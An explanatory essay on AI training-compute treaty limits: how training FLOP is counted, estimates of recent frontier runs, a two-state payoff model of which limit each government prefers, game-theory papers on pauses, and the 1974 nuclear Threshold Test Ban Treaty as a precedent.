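# Why states prefer an AI training limit set just above their own plans

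## What a training limit is and why its level is disputed

A training limit is a treaty rule that forbids anyone in the member states from training an artificial intelligence model with more than a fixed amount of computation, such as 10^26 FLOP. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Researchers have drafted agreements around such a limit, but no governments have yet negotiated over one.

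The level of a training limit would be in dispute from the start, because the same limit would restrict some parties much more than others. Poleg shows in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, with data up to August 2026, that the United States and China account for nearly all the computation that goes into the most advanced models. The largest known American runs are more than ten times the size of the Chinese ones, so a limit that no Chinese company would reach for years could stop an American company's next project. Each state therefore has a reason to ask for a limit that allows its own planned runs and stops anyone who would go further.

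Existing laws use similar compute thresholds, but with much milder effects than a training limit. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on anyone who trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Over 30 models had passed that threshold by June 2025, according to *Data on AI Models*, a public database maintained by the nonprofit Epoch AI, and the Act did not ban any of them for doing so. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also contained a compute threshold, but President Trump revoked the order. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal survey of such rules, recommends this milder use of thresholds, as a filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny.

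Some proposals combine a ban with a lower threshold for reporting and approval. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires developers to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and get approval in advance. Only the ban is a training limit. A company can still train a model above a reporting threshold, and may get a licence to train one above a licensing threshold, but it can't train a model that a ban rules out. Its government therefore has far more reason to care whether a ban is set at 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP.

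### Counting the operations

In a training run, thousands of chips work through a large body of text and other data for weeks or months and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. The FLOP of the run is the total work the chips do. Chip makers quote a different figure, FLOP per second, which is a speed. If that is the reading on a car's speedometer, the FLOP of a run is the distance on the odometer. The total follows from four quantities:

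total FLOP = number of chips × rated speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that the developer actually gets. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

The largest data centre in operation can serve as an example. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a page updated on 12 August 2026, estimates that the site of that name in Memphis, Tennessee, holds the equivalent of 1.112 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The specification of one H100 is 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Suppose that a developer had the whole site for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, and achieved a utilisation of 40% (both figures are assumptions):

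1.112 × 10^6 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 6.8 × 10^27 FLOP

With 16-bit arithmetic, the chips run at about half the speed, so the total halves. In practice, SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor all use the site, and a developer with a third of it would reach about 2.3 × 10^27 in the same time.

Under this formula, a developer could in theory use fewer chips by training for longer. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Nobody trains models that way, but the example shows why a low limit is harder to police than a high one. A run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips is much harder to notice than a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000.

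People worry about what a model can do, but developers learn its capabilities only after they have trained it, when any dangerous model already exists. A training limit therefore counts operations (FLOP), which a developer can calculate from the plan before the run begins and an inspector with access to the chips can check from outside. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that the largest runs take millions of dollars and specialised hardware, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms.

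### The largest runs so far

Most figures for actual runs are outside estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI (now the AI division of SpaceX) released the model in July 2025. The table compares it with other recent models for which Epoch AI has published a FLOP estimate. The confidence labels are Epoch's own. The last column is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one.

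| Model | Developer | Released | Training FLOP | Confidence | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI, United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | speculative | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | speculative | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba, China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | speculative | 144.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI, China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | likely | 148.4 |
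| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek, China | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | likely | 149.7 |

Grok 4 has the largest known training run, but it may not be the largest. The same data include no FLOP figure for the strongest American models of the first half of 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, and either of those two could have used more training compute. The Grok 4 figure is also uncertain because it is based largely on public statements by xAI, which Epoch AI describes as often vague.

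The obvious gap on the Chinese side is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 104 billion activated parameters, the ones the model uses for each piece of text. That is a little over twice the 49 billion that GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Training computation grows roughly in proportion to activated parameters multiplied by the amount of data. If Moonshot used about as much data as DeepSeek did, K3 took something like 2 × 10^25 FLOP. This is a rough estimate, and a different amount of data could easily change it by a factor of two.

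### How closely FLOP tracks capability

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores slightly higher than Grok 4 on the index with about a fiftieth of the computation. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, and Grok 4 is probably inefficient for its size, so the comparison overstates DeepSeek's advantage. Even so, a fiftyfold difference is large if computation is supposed to stand in for capability.

Better methods explain some of it. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year, and adds that the recent trend looks faster. At threefold a year, the nine months between the two models account for a factor of between two and three. Chinese developers have had a particular motive to reduce computation, because American export controls keep the most advanced chips from them. In early 2026, Moonshot AI's president, Yutong Zhang, said her company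 lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had turned to research and efficiency instead (Fortune, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot says scaling efficiency improved roughly 2.5 times from Kimi K2 to K3.

Another part of the gap comes from developers training their models on the output of stronger ones, which is loosely called distillation. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI guesses, with little confidence, that this reduces the computation needed several-fold.

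A fixed treaty limit therefore permits more capable models over time. If the threefold rate held, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would, after two years, permit models as capable as those that take 9 × 10^26 FLOP today. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that better data and algorithms would keep improving AI under a limit, even one below the size of current training runs. MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by also restricting algorithmic research, which is a much more intrusive demand on states.

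A model's performance also depends on computation used after the main training run. Developers refine the model with further training, and they can use more computation each time it runs, for instance by letting it reason at length before it answers. The effect of either on performance is less well understood than the effect of the main run. There is also no agreed way to count training computation. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase on general data, whereas the EU's Act counts everything that improves the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Two governments could therefore sign a treaty that sets the limit at 10^26 FLOP and count different computation toward it.

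The level of the limit still matters. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. Epoch's essay on distillation concludes that compute is still the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and that a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute probably can't make up the whole difference through ingenuity. A state that held its rival to a tenth of the compute would slow it down, but by less than a factor of ten.

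Nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to produce a dangerous capability, so a government can defend a wide range of limits as prudent, including whichever one suits its own companies. MIRI acknowledges this uncertainty and calls its proposed ban at 10^24 FLOP a gamble. More computation lowers a model's prediction error smoothly, but particular abilities may arrive in jumps. During the development of GPT-3, an early language model, the ability to do arithmetic seemed to appear suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, although some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored.

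### The next runs, and who knows about them

In a negotiation, each side's planned scale matters more than the size of its past runs. Planned scale is the FLOP of the largest training run that the state, or a company in it, intends to carry out while the treaty is in force. Public disclosures reveal very little about it. For example, SpaceX said in its stock-market filing of May 2026, quoted by Willison (2026), that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, but it gave no FLOP figure.

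The computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If growth continues at that rate from Grok 4, the largest training run would reach 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026 and a little over 10^28 by July 2027. This projection extends the trend from a speculative estimate of the computation used to train Grok 4.

Planned data centers would have the capacity for this. Epoch's August 2026 projection has Colossus 2 growing to 1.824 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2027, enough for about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP on the assumptions used above. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. At Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, three months at that rate come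 to 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP. However, developers don't normally use a whole site for one run, and final training runs account for only a minority of what companies spend on computation for research and development (Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

Chinese capacity is much smaller. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to a 6 November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Running the whole site for ninety days would still yield nearly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the amount used to train Grok 4. If the compute used in Chinese training runs also grew fivefold a year from the rough figure for Kimi K3, it would reach 10^26 FLOP around the middle of 2027.

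Companies hold most of the real plans and guard them. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes that the exact computation behind leading models is often proprietary. A ministry can ask its own companies, and some will answer candidly, but a company that expects a treaty has a reason to influence what its government believes about its needs. The information is also split between firms. Cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so the firm that runs the chips is usually not the one that decides what to train on them.

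Plans also change, sometimes by more than the gap between two candidate limits. Each new GPT model up to GPT-4 was about a hundred times the size of the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. Epoch's estimate for the model OpenAI released is a fifteenth of that. A government that had bargained in 2024 based on the old pattern would have fought for a limit high enough to allow compute that its company turned out not to use.

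Suppose the United States and China met in early 2027 to choose between three limits. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would forbid another run the size of Grok 4, and Epoch AI projects about 30 models above that level by the start of the year. It would allow every Chinese run in the table, with room for larger ones. A limit of 10^27 is above every known run in either country but below where the American trend points, so it would constrain the next American projects while leaving Chinese developers years of growth. A limit of 10^28 would be slack at first, meaning that it forced nobody to do less than planned, and would begin to matter only when a company used the whole of one of the largest sites for a single run. The three limits would stop different parties at different times, and each government has a preferred level, either one of these three or somewhere in between. The question is whether that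 level is just above the government's own plans.

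## A worked example: where two states would each put the limit

A simple model of two states can show when a government would put the limit just above its own plans and when it would want a much lower one. The state that plans the larger training run is the leader, and the other is the follower. In this example, the leader plans a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP and the follower plans one of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a sixth of the size. Each state's ideal limit is the training limit it would choose if it could decide alone for both.

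The plans are invented but close to current practice. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about twice the estimate for Grok 4. The leader's plan is three times the GPT-6 Astra figure. The follower's plan is roughly what Huawei's whole Horinger site could deliver in ninety days, which is ambitious for a Chinese developer. Some American developers work at a smaller scale. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP. A commenter there notes that the largest Claude models may have taken more.

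### The payoffs

The model measures each run by its base-10 logarithm, which gives 27.48 for the leader's plan and 26.70 for the follower's. Every tenfold increase then counts the same, whether it is from 10^24 to 10^25 or from 10^26 to 10^27. Under a limit, each state trains the smaller of its plan and the limit. Its payoff is:

payoff = a × own run − b × rival's run − r × larger of the two runs

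The weight a is the value of a state's own capability, b is the harm it suffers from its rival's capability, and r is the danger both states share, which grows with the largest training run anywhere. Both states have the same weights. Only differences between payoffs matter, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

Raising the limit tenfold has different effects depending on where it stands:

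- Below both plans, each state's payoff changes by a − b − r, because both runs grow.
- Between the two plans, only the leader's run grows. The leader's payoff changes by a − r and the follower's by −(b + r).
- Above both plans, nothing changes.

The table shows what each state gains or loses from a limit, compared with having none, under two sets of weights.

| Limit (FLOP) | Leader, a=3, b=1, r=1 | Follower, a=3, b=1, r=1 | Leader, a=2, b=1.5, r=1 | Follower, a=2, b=1.5, r=1 |
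|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | −3.26 | −0.14 | +0.07 | +2.79 |
| 10^26 | −2.26 | +0.86 | −0.43 | +2.29 |
| 5 × 10^26 | −1.56 | +1.56 | −0.78 | +1.95 |
| 10^27 | −0.95 | +0.95 | −0.48 | +1.19 |
| 3 × 10^27 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a=3, b=1 and r=1, each state wants a limit at its own plan. The follower does best at 5 × 10^26, where it gives up nothing and the leader loses its whole lead. A higher limit would only let the leader pull ahead. The leader does equally well with any limit at or above 3 × 10^27, and worse with a lower one. The follower gains so much from a limit that it would accept one as low as 1.4 × 10^25, far below its own plan, rather than have none.

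### When a state wants less than it plans

The result changes if states care less about their own capability and more about their rival's. With a=2, b=1.5 and r=1, the follower wants the lowest available limit. Every cut in the limit reduces its own run, but it values the rival's smaller run and the lower danger more than the capability it loses.

The leader's preference has two peaks. Its worst outcome is a limit at the follower's plan, which removes its whole lead and lowers the danger only a little. The leader does better if the limit moves up or down from there. If the lowest available limit is 10^25 FLOP, the leader prefers it to a limit at its own plan, but only by 0.07. If the leader planned a run of 10^28 FLOP instead, it would prefer the limit at its own plan by 0.45.

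The leader is comparing two quantities. A limit below the follower's plan brings it b + r − a for each order of magnitude of the joint cut, and costs it a − r for each order of magnitude of the lead it gives up. It therefore prefers the low limit if:

(b + r − a) × (depth of the cut below the follower's plan) > (a − r) × (size of the lead)

In the example, the left side is 0.5 × 1.70 = 0.85 and the right side is 1 × 0.78 = 0.78. The two sides would be equal at a sevenfold lead, so a plan of about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP, 18% larger than the one assumed, is enough to reverse the choice. The choice also depends on which limits are proposed. The leader prefers its own plan if nobody proposes a limit below 10^26, but if somebody proposes 10^24, even a leader with a plan of 10^28 narrowly prefers that limit. A modest change in a government's plans or in the proposals before it may therefore shift its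 preferred limit by several orders of magnitude.

If r is above a, both states want the lowest limit. But a leader with those weights would gain by cutting its run to the follower's size even without a treaty, so it would not carry out its plan. This case makes most sense when a company sets the plan and its government worries more about the danger than the company does. The government might then welcome a treaty that restrains its own industry.

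So a state wants the treaty to cut both runs if r is above a − b, and the leader would cut its own run unilaterally if r is above a. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has two similar cutoffs in a fuller model. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both firms' profits. If the danger is below the lower cutoff, the firms race. Between the cutoffs, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. Above the upper cutoff, mutual restraint is still an equilibrium but mutual racing is not.

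In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples from this middle range, a small leader gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races at once, and 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. Both firms would still do better if both held back. They built the model for profit-maximising firms, but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Tan (2025) is more pessimistic, concluding in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that greater danger does not slow the race. In his model, a catastrophe harms both competitors whichever of them causes it, so the harm doesn't affect a competitor's choice between deploying first and waiting. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the danger exceeds the advantage of being first. Their competitors choose before the race starts, whereas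 Tan assumes that it is already under way and that the rival will keep accelerating.

The worked example shows a milder version of Tan's effect. The follower's run doesn't affect the shared danger because the leader's run is larger, so r gives the follower no reason to hold back alone. A treaty limit changes this by cutting both runs together. Tan's result is therefore a strong argument against expecting voluntary restraint, but a weaker one against a limit that both states can enforce.

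### How much headroom a state wants

A state's headroom is the gap between its plan and the limit it asks for, expressed here as a multiple of the plan. A follower that is sure of both plans wants no headroom, because the leader would use it. A leader that is sure of both plans is indifferent among all limits above its own plan, so it has no reason to prefer 4 × 10^27 to 10^30. The leader has a reason to ask for a limit just above its plan only when it is uncertain about the plans.

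The leader may be unsure how much computation it will need. A training recipe may require more than expected, and a treaty is hard to amend once it is in force, so the leader has reason to prefer a higher limit. If this were its only doubt, it would want no limit at all, since extra room could only help. But it may also prefer a lower limit because it fears that its rival will go further than expected, perhaps with a secret project or a sudden supply of chips.

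Suppose that the loss from a bad limit grows in proportion to the error, measured in orders of magnitude, and that a limit that is too low costs four times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. Raising the limit slightly helps if the true need is above it and hurts if the need is below. The state should therefore keep raising it until:

4 × (chance that the need is above the limit) = 1 × (chance that the need is below it)

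This happens when the chance that the need is below the limit reaches 80%, so the best limit is the 80th percentile of the state's own uncertain need. In general, this chance equals the loss from setting the limit too low divided by the sum of the losses from setting it too low and too high.

Suppose the uncertainty follows a bell curve centred on the plan, with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.3 orders of magnitude. The true need then has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of two of the plan. The 80th percentile is 0.84 standard deviations above the centre, so each state would set the limit at 10^(0.84 × 0.3), or about 1.8, times its plan. The leader would ask for 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP and the follower for about 9 × 10^26, which is less than a third of the leader's plan.

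| Cost of too low : too high | Spread 0.1 | Spread 0.3 | Spread 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 : 1 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 4 : 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 : 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 : 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

A spread of 0.3 may be too narrow. GPT-5 fell short of the pattern described in Transformer by a factor of fifteen, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, which is four times the assumed spread. A company knows more about its next model than an outsider extrapolating from a trend, but a treaty would have to cover several generations of models.

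The payoff model also suggests where a ratio like 4 to 1 might come from. Suppose again that a=3, b=1 and r=1, and that the leader thinks there is some chance the follower will attempt a run larger than any limit under discussion. The higher the leader thinks that chance is, the closer to its own plan it wants the limit. If the chance is 1 in 10, the leader's best limit has headroom of 2.5. At 2 in 9, the headroom is 1.8, which puts the limit exactly at the 80th percentile, and at 1 in 2 the headroom is 1.2.

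The follower expects the leader to use all the room that a limit allows, so it loses b + r = 2 for each order of magnitude that the limit is too high. For each order of magnitude that the limit is too low, it loses a = 3 in capability but gets 2 back because the leader's run shrinks too, which leaves a net loss of 1. Since a limit that is too low does half as much harm as one that is too high, the follower's best limit is only 0.74 times its plan, or 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP. A follower that is sure the leader will fill the limit wants headroom only if a is more than twice b + r, and for headroom of 1.8, a would have to be five times b + r.

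The idea that states want a limit just above their own plans therefore fits a nervous leader better than a follower. A follower would ask for a limit above its own plans if it valued its own progress very highly or doubted that the leader would use the extra room.

### Two models in which states accept a pause

Two papers from 2026 model rival states that accept much more restraint out of self-interest. Both papers study a pause in development, which is similar to a limit set far below both states' plans.

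*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) starts with a follower six months behind the leader. This is close to the average lag of Chinese models in Epoch AI's data, which is seven months, with a range of four to 14. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Because that source shrinks as the gap closes, the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.

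Each government then chooses whether to pause or advance. Its payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly without being caught, 1.0 if both advance and 0.6 if it pauses while the other advances. These payoffs assume a 10% chance of catastrophe if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Each government prefers a joint pause to a race but would advance secretly if nobody were watching, so a joint pause depends on monitoring.

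A government that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and restarts its own programme. If the chance of timely discovery is at least 32%, cheating yields on average no more than the 2.5 from keeping the pause, so the government stays honest. Better monitoring costs more, and neither government will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains from a pause over a race. With the most monitoring they would fund, it takes 6.89 months to reach a 32% chance of discovery. The pause can therefore hold only while a cheating follower would need at least that long to catch up.

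The follower's catch-up time shrinks during the pause even if both sides comply. Models stay frozen but chips keep accumulating, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. It drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

The date depends heavily on what Gan assumes about the lead, the danger and verification:

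- **The lead.** A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. No pause could even begin at the assumed monitoring cost.
- **The danger.** If a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than answer a breakout by restarting the race, so its threat deters nobody. A pause is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the chance is 28%, a pause is worth so little that it lasts until month 0.1.
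- **Verification.** Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it rules a pause out from the start.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values behind them, so the 18.9 months do not predict how long a real pause would last. Gan also assumes that a country gains something decisive by overtaking a paused rival. In the simulation, the leader still reaches the final milestone first after its scheduled restart, so a follower's breakout would achieve little if only the finish mattered. The more robust result is that a pause becomes harder to sustain as hardware accumulates, even when neither side has cheated.

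The other paper, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), is about a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. It models two states that choose once, at the same time, between pausing and racing. A state that wins the race by rushing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. The outcome depends on the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage, the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and the harm from losing control, measured against the value of a safe win.

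For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with low technological uncertainty, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues give three outcomes, depending on the ratio of how bad losing control is to how good a safe win is. If the ratio is below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each does what it expects the other to do. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. With a winner's advantage of 0.7 instead of 1, the lower threshold drops to 0.8.

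The model leaves out verification, although the paper acknowledges that a moratorium could be infeasible without it. In the model, neither state wants to cheat on a pause when the danger is high enough, so inspectors would only have to reassure each side about the other. In Gan's game, both governments always want to cheat, and inspectors have to deter them. The worked example is closer to Gan's game, because with a=2, b=1.5 and r=1, each state may favour a low limit for both but would still secretly exceed it if it could.

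Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly perceive the danger as high. Their evidence is mostly open letters, American opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. They also cite President Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force. This evidence shows growing concern among experts and the public, but it doesn't show that either government rates the danger near the threshold.

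The papers also differ from the worked example on which state resists. In the worked example, the follower gladly accepts a low limit and the leader may refuse. In the moratorium game, the state that is behind has more reason to refuse. For instance, if it has a 12% chance of winning when both states pause, it can raise that to 38% by racing alone. The results differ because a pause in either paper preserves the leader's advantage. Gan's pause freezes the capability gap. In the moratorium game, "pausing" means developing with maximum safety, so the leader keeps its better odds of winning.

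A common training limit below both plans would make the two states' largest runs equal and erase the leader's planned advantage. If a treaty instead cut both runs by the same factor, a leader with a=2, b=1.5 and r=1 would gain 0.5 for every order of magnitude of the cut, however large its lead. The leader could therefore support a pause that kept it ahead but reject a common limit of 10^25 FLOP.

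## The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, 1974

The closest precedent for a training limit is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed on 3 July 1974. It forbids both countries from testing nuclear weapons with yields above 150 kilotons. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of chemical explosive, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons. A 1963 treaty had already confined the two countries' tests to underground sites.

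The 1974 treaty has the same form as a training limit. It sets both sides the same cap on the size of each test and leaves them free to test below it. Both governments kept their test plans secret, and both had powerful agencies with programmes to protect. The United States has since declassified many of its papers, so the evidence on how it chose a number is unusually good. The evidence on the Soviet side is mostly recollections.

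### What each side wanted to go on testing

Before Secretary of State Henry Kissinger went to Moscow in March 1974, his staff compared the possible agreements for him. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* explained that the United States would try to set a limit on test size based on what its seismometers could verify and "the level of testing we wished to permit".

The first standard would have allowed a much lower limit than 150 kilotons. Lodal was confident that the United States could verify a limit at seismic magnitude 4.5, the signal from an explosion of about 5 kilotons in hard rock or 50 in soft rock. The treaty's limit is between three and thirty times as high. Detection doesn't explain that difference, which is probably due to the tests that governments wanted to keep.

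Soon afterwards, Lodal wrote a second *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, this time with Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a close adviser of Kissinger's at the State Department. They considered a limit at magnitude 5.75, or about 140 kilotons in hard rock, and warned that it would be "an international laughing matter" unless both sides also committed to lowering it. Yet they advised Kissinger to propose either no figure or a very high one, such as 5.75, until the agencies in Washington had reached some consensus.

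Those agencies were the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which designed and built the warheads. They disliked any limit because they expected it to lead to a complete ban, but a high limit bothered them least. By June they jointly wanted a limit at magnitude 5.8, permission for five larger tests a year for a limited period, and a start no earlier than July 1976, according to NonProArchive's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974). If the staff's figures for hard rock are right, magnitude 5.8 corresponds to roughly 160 kilotons.

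Nixon settled the American terms the same month. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, Kissinger told the agencies that the limit had to be at least 100 kilotons and could not take effect before 1 January 1976. He also passed on an order for the Defense Department and the AEC to draw up a programme that would complete all essential tests above 100 kilotons by that date. Nixon could therefore accept a 100-kiloton limit even though his laboratories still needed larger tests, which they would carry out before it took effect.

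Roland Timerbaev, who represented the Foreign Ministry on the Soviet delegation, recalled decades later that the Soviet weapons agencies had wanted a graduated allowance, apparently for each year, of one or two explosions above a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four of 500 kilotons, and further ones at lower yields. He no longer remembered the exact figures.

The two sides did not agree on the allowance. The American negotiators would not discuss specific figures, and Nixon had told them to oppose any quota of tests between a lower and an upper threshold. The Soviet delegation also realised that such a complicated scheme would need stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept, and that a treaty permitting megaton tests would be hard to defend abroad.

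The two military establishments had both asked for a limit with an allowance for some tests above it, but the Soviet allowance was larger. The Soviet Union had also done more high-yield testing, with 18 tests above 150 kilotons between 1969 and 1973 by its own official count, compared with seven American tests according to press reports in 1975. In the terms of the worked example, the Soviet Union was the leader, the state with the larger plans, so a single limit near what the Americans needed would restrict it more.

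### Conflicting accounts of the number

The negotiators spent five weeks in Moscow and drafted nearly all of the treaty except the yield limit. In *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Ifft describes both delegations as guarded, each waiting for the other to state a preference. He was deputy to the chief American negotiator, Walter Stoessel, and remembers the American range as 100 to 200 kilotons, with some colleagues wanting more. Near the end, Stoessel asked each member of his team for a figure. The State Department and the arms control agency recommended lower figures than the Defense Department did. The two delegations then left a blank in the text for Nixon and Brezhnev to fill.

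Two American officials later gave very different accounts of how the limit came to be 150 kilotons. General Ernest Graves, who dealt with the weapons programme at the AEC, remembered a proposal for 50 kilotons. He asked the laboratories to study it, and they concluded that it would seriously hamper their work on better designs. They argued that if designers could halve the weight of a warhead with a given yield, the missile could be smaller and cheaper, which would save far more than the tests cost. Graves believed that because of these objections, the final limit was three times the one proposed.

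William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger and attended the summit, described a number that came down. He told his version at an American embassy reception in Moscow in March 1984, and Timerbaev wrote it in his diary the next day. According to Hyland, the American military wanted 600 kilotons and Kissinger thought that far too high. Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, then agreed on 200, but Kissinger changed his mind and had Nixon propose 150 at the summit. The Soviet leaders withdrew to another room and came back with their consent. Gromyko protested that the Americans had already accepted 200, and Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, told him to sit down and listen. (Timerbaev had that last detail from the Soviet interpreter.)

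The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the official American record of the summit, supports only part of this. Kissinger told the meeting that the American side had proposed 150 kilotons to Gromyko that morning, with no second threshold. Brezhnev accepted, calling this a "big concession" and saying he was fully meeting the American proposal. Gromyko spoke about the number only to supply the word "kilotons" when Brezhnev paused, and nobody mentioned 200 or 600 during the exchange.

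| Who favoured the figure | Limit in kilotons | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed American officials, early 1974 | 50 | Graves, from memory |
| Kissinger's staff, March | about 140, as a "very high" option | Lodal and Sonnenfeldt |
| American military, undated | 600 | Hyland, in Timerbaev's diary |
| Defense Department and AEC, June | roughly 160, plus five larger tests a year at first | NonProArchive |
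| Nixon, June | at least 100 | Kissinger |
| American delegation, May and June | 100 to 200 | Ifft |
| Kissinger and Gromyko, before the summit | 200 | Hyland, in Timerbaev's diary |
| Nixon and Brezhnev, at the summit | 150 | State Department |

Graves and Hyland may have been describing different months, so both could be right about the figures. The proposal that alarmed the laboratories may have been the staff's middle option in March, a limit of magnitude 4.5, which allowed tests of up to 50 kilotons in soft rock. But Graves says the weapons establishment forced the number up, while Hyland says Kissinger forced it down.

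The papers from 1974 fit Graves's account better on this point. By June the Defense Department and the AEC wanted a permanent limit of roughly 160 kilotons. They got 150, but lost the temporary allowance for larger tests. Hyland may have been thinking of the size of those larger tests when he spoke of 600 kilotons, but that is a guess, and his account was recorded secondhand ten years later. An earlier understanding at 200 kilotons is easier to believe. It is within the range Ifft remembers and would explain why Brezhnev described 150 as a concession, although the Soviet agencies' wish for megaton tests would explain that too.

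The American proposal of 150 kilotons was 1.5 times the lowest limit Nixon would accept, which was 100 kilotons. This ratio is not comparable to the headroom of 1.8 in the worked example, though the two numbers are close, because Nixon's minimum was not the size of the largest test his agencies planned. Several of the tests they still wanted were much larger than 150 kilotons.

### A late start as protection

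The agencies protected those tests by delaying the start date. Graves insisted on, and got, 18 months between the signing and the start, and extra money to complete the programmes that needed high yields. Britain, which worked closely with the United States on nuclear weapons, had a similar interest. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt expected it to want its own new warhead fully tested before any limit took effect. That testing would take about two years, or less than one in a crash programme.

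Gromyko wanted the limit to begin on 1 January 1976. According to a State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* from two days before the signing, he objected that waiting until 1 July would undermine the treaty's authority. Kissinger said January was too complicated for the Americans, although Nixon's order in June had allowed that date. The agencies had probably found they needed longer. Graves recalls that the test teams struggled to finish the programme even with the time they got.

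The two ministers settled the date the next day by haggling, according to another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*. Kissinger rejected January and jokingly suggested 27 May, his birthday. Gromyko offered 1 March, Kissinger asked for 15 April, and Gromyko countered with 31 March, adding some peanuts to the offer. Kissinger held out for April, then accepted 31 March. That date was one day short of the midpoint between 1 January and 1 July, and almost 21 months after the signing.

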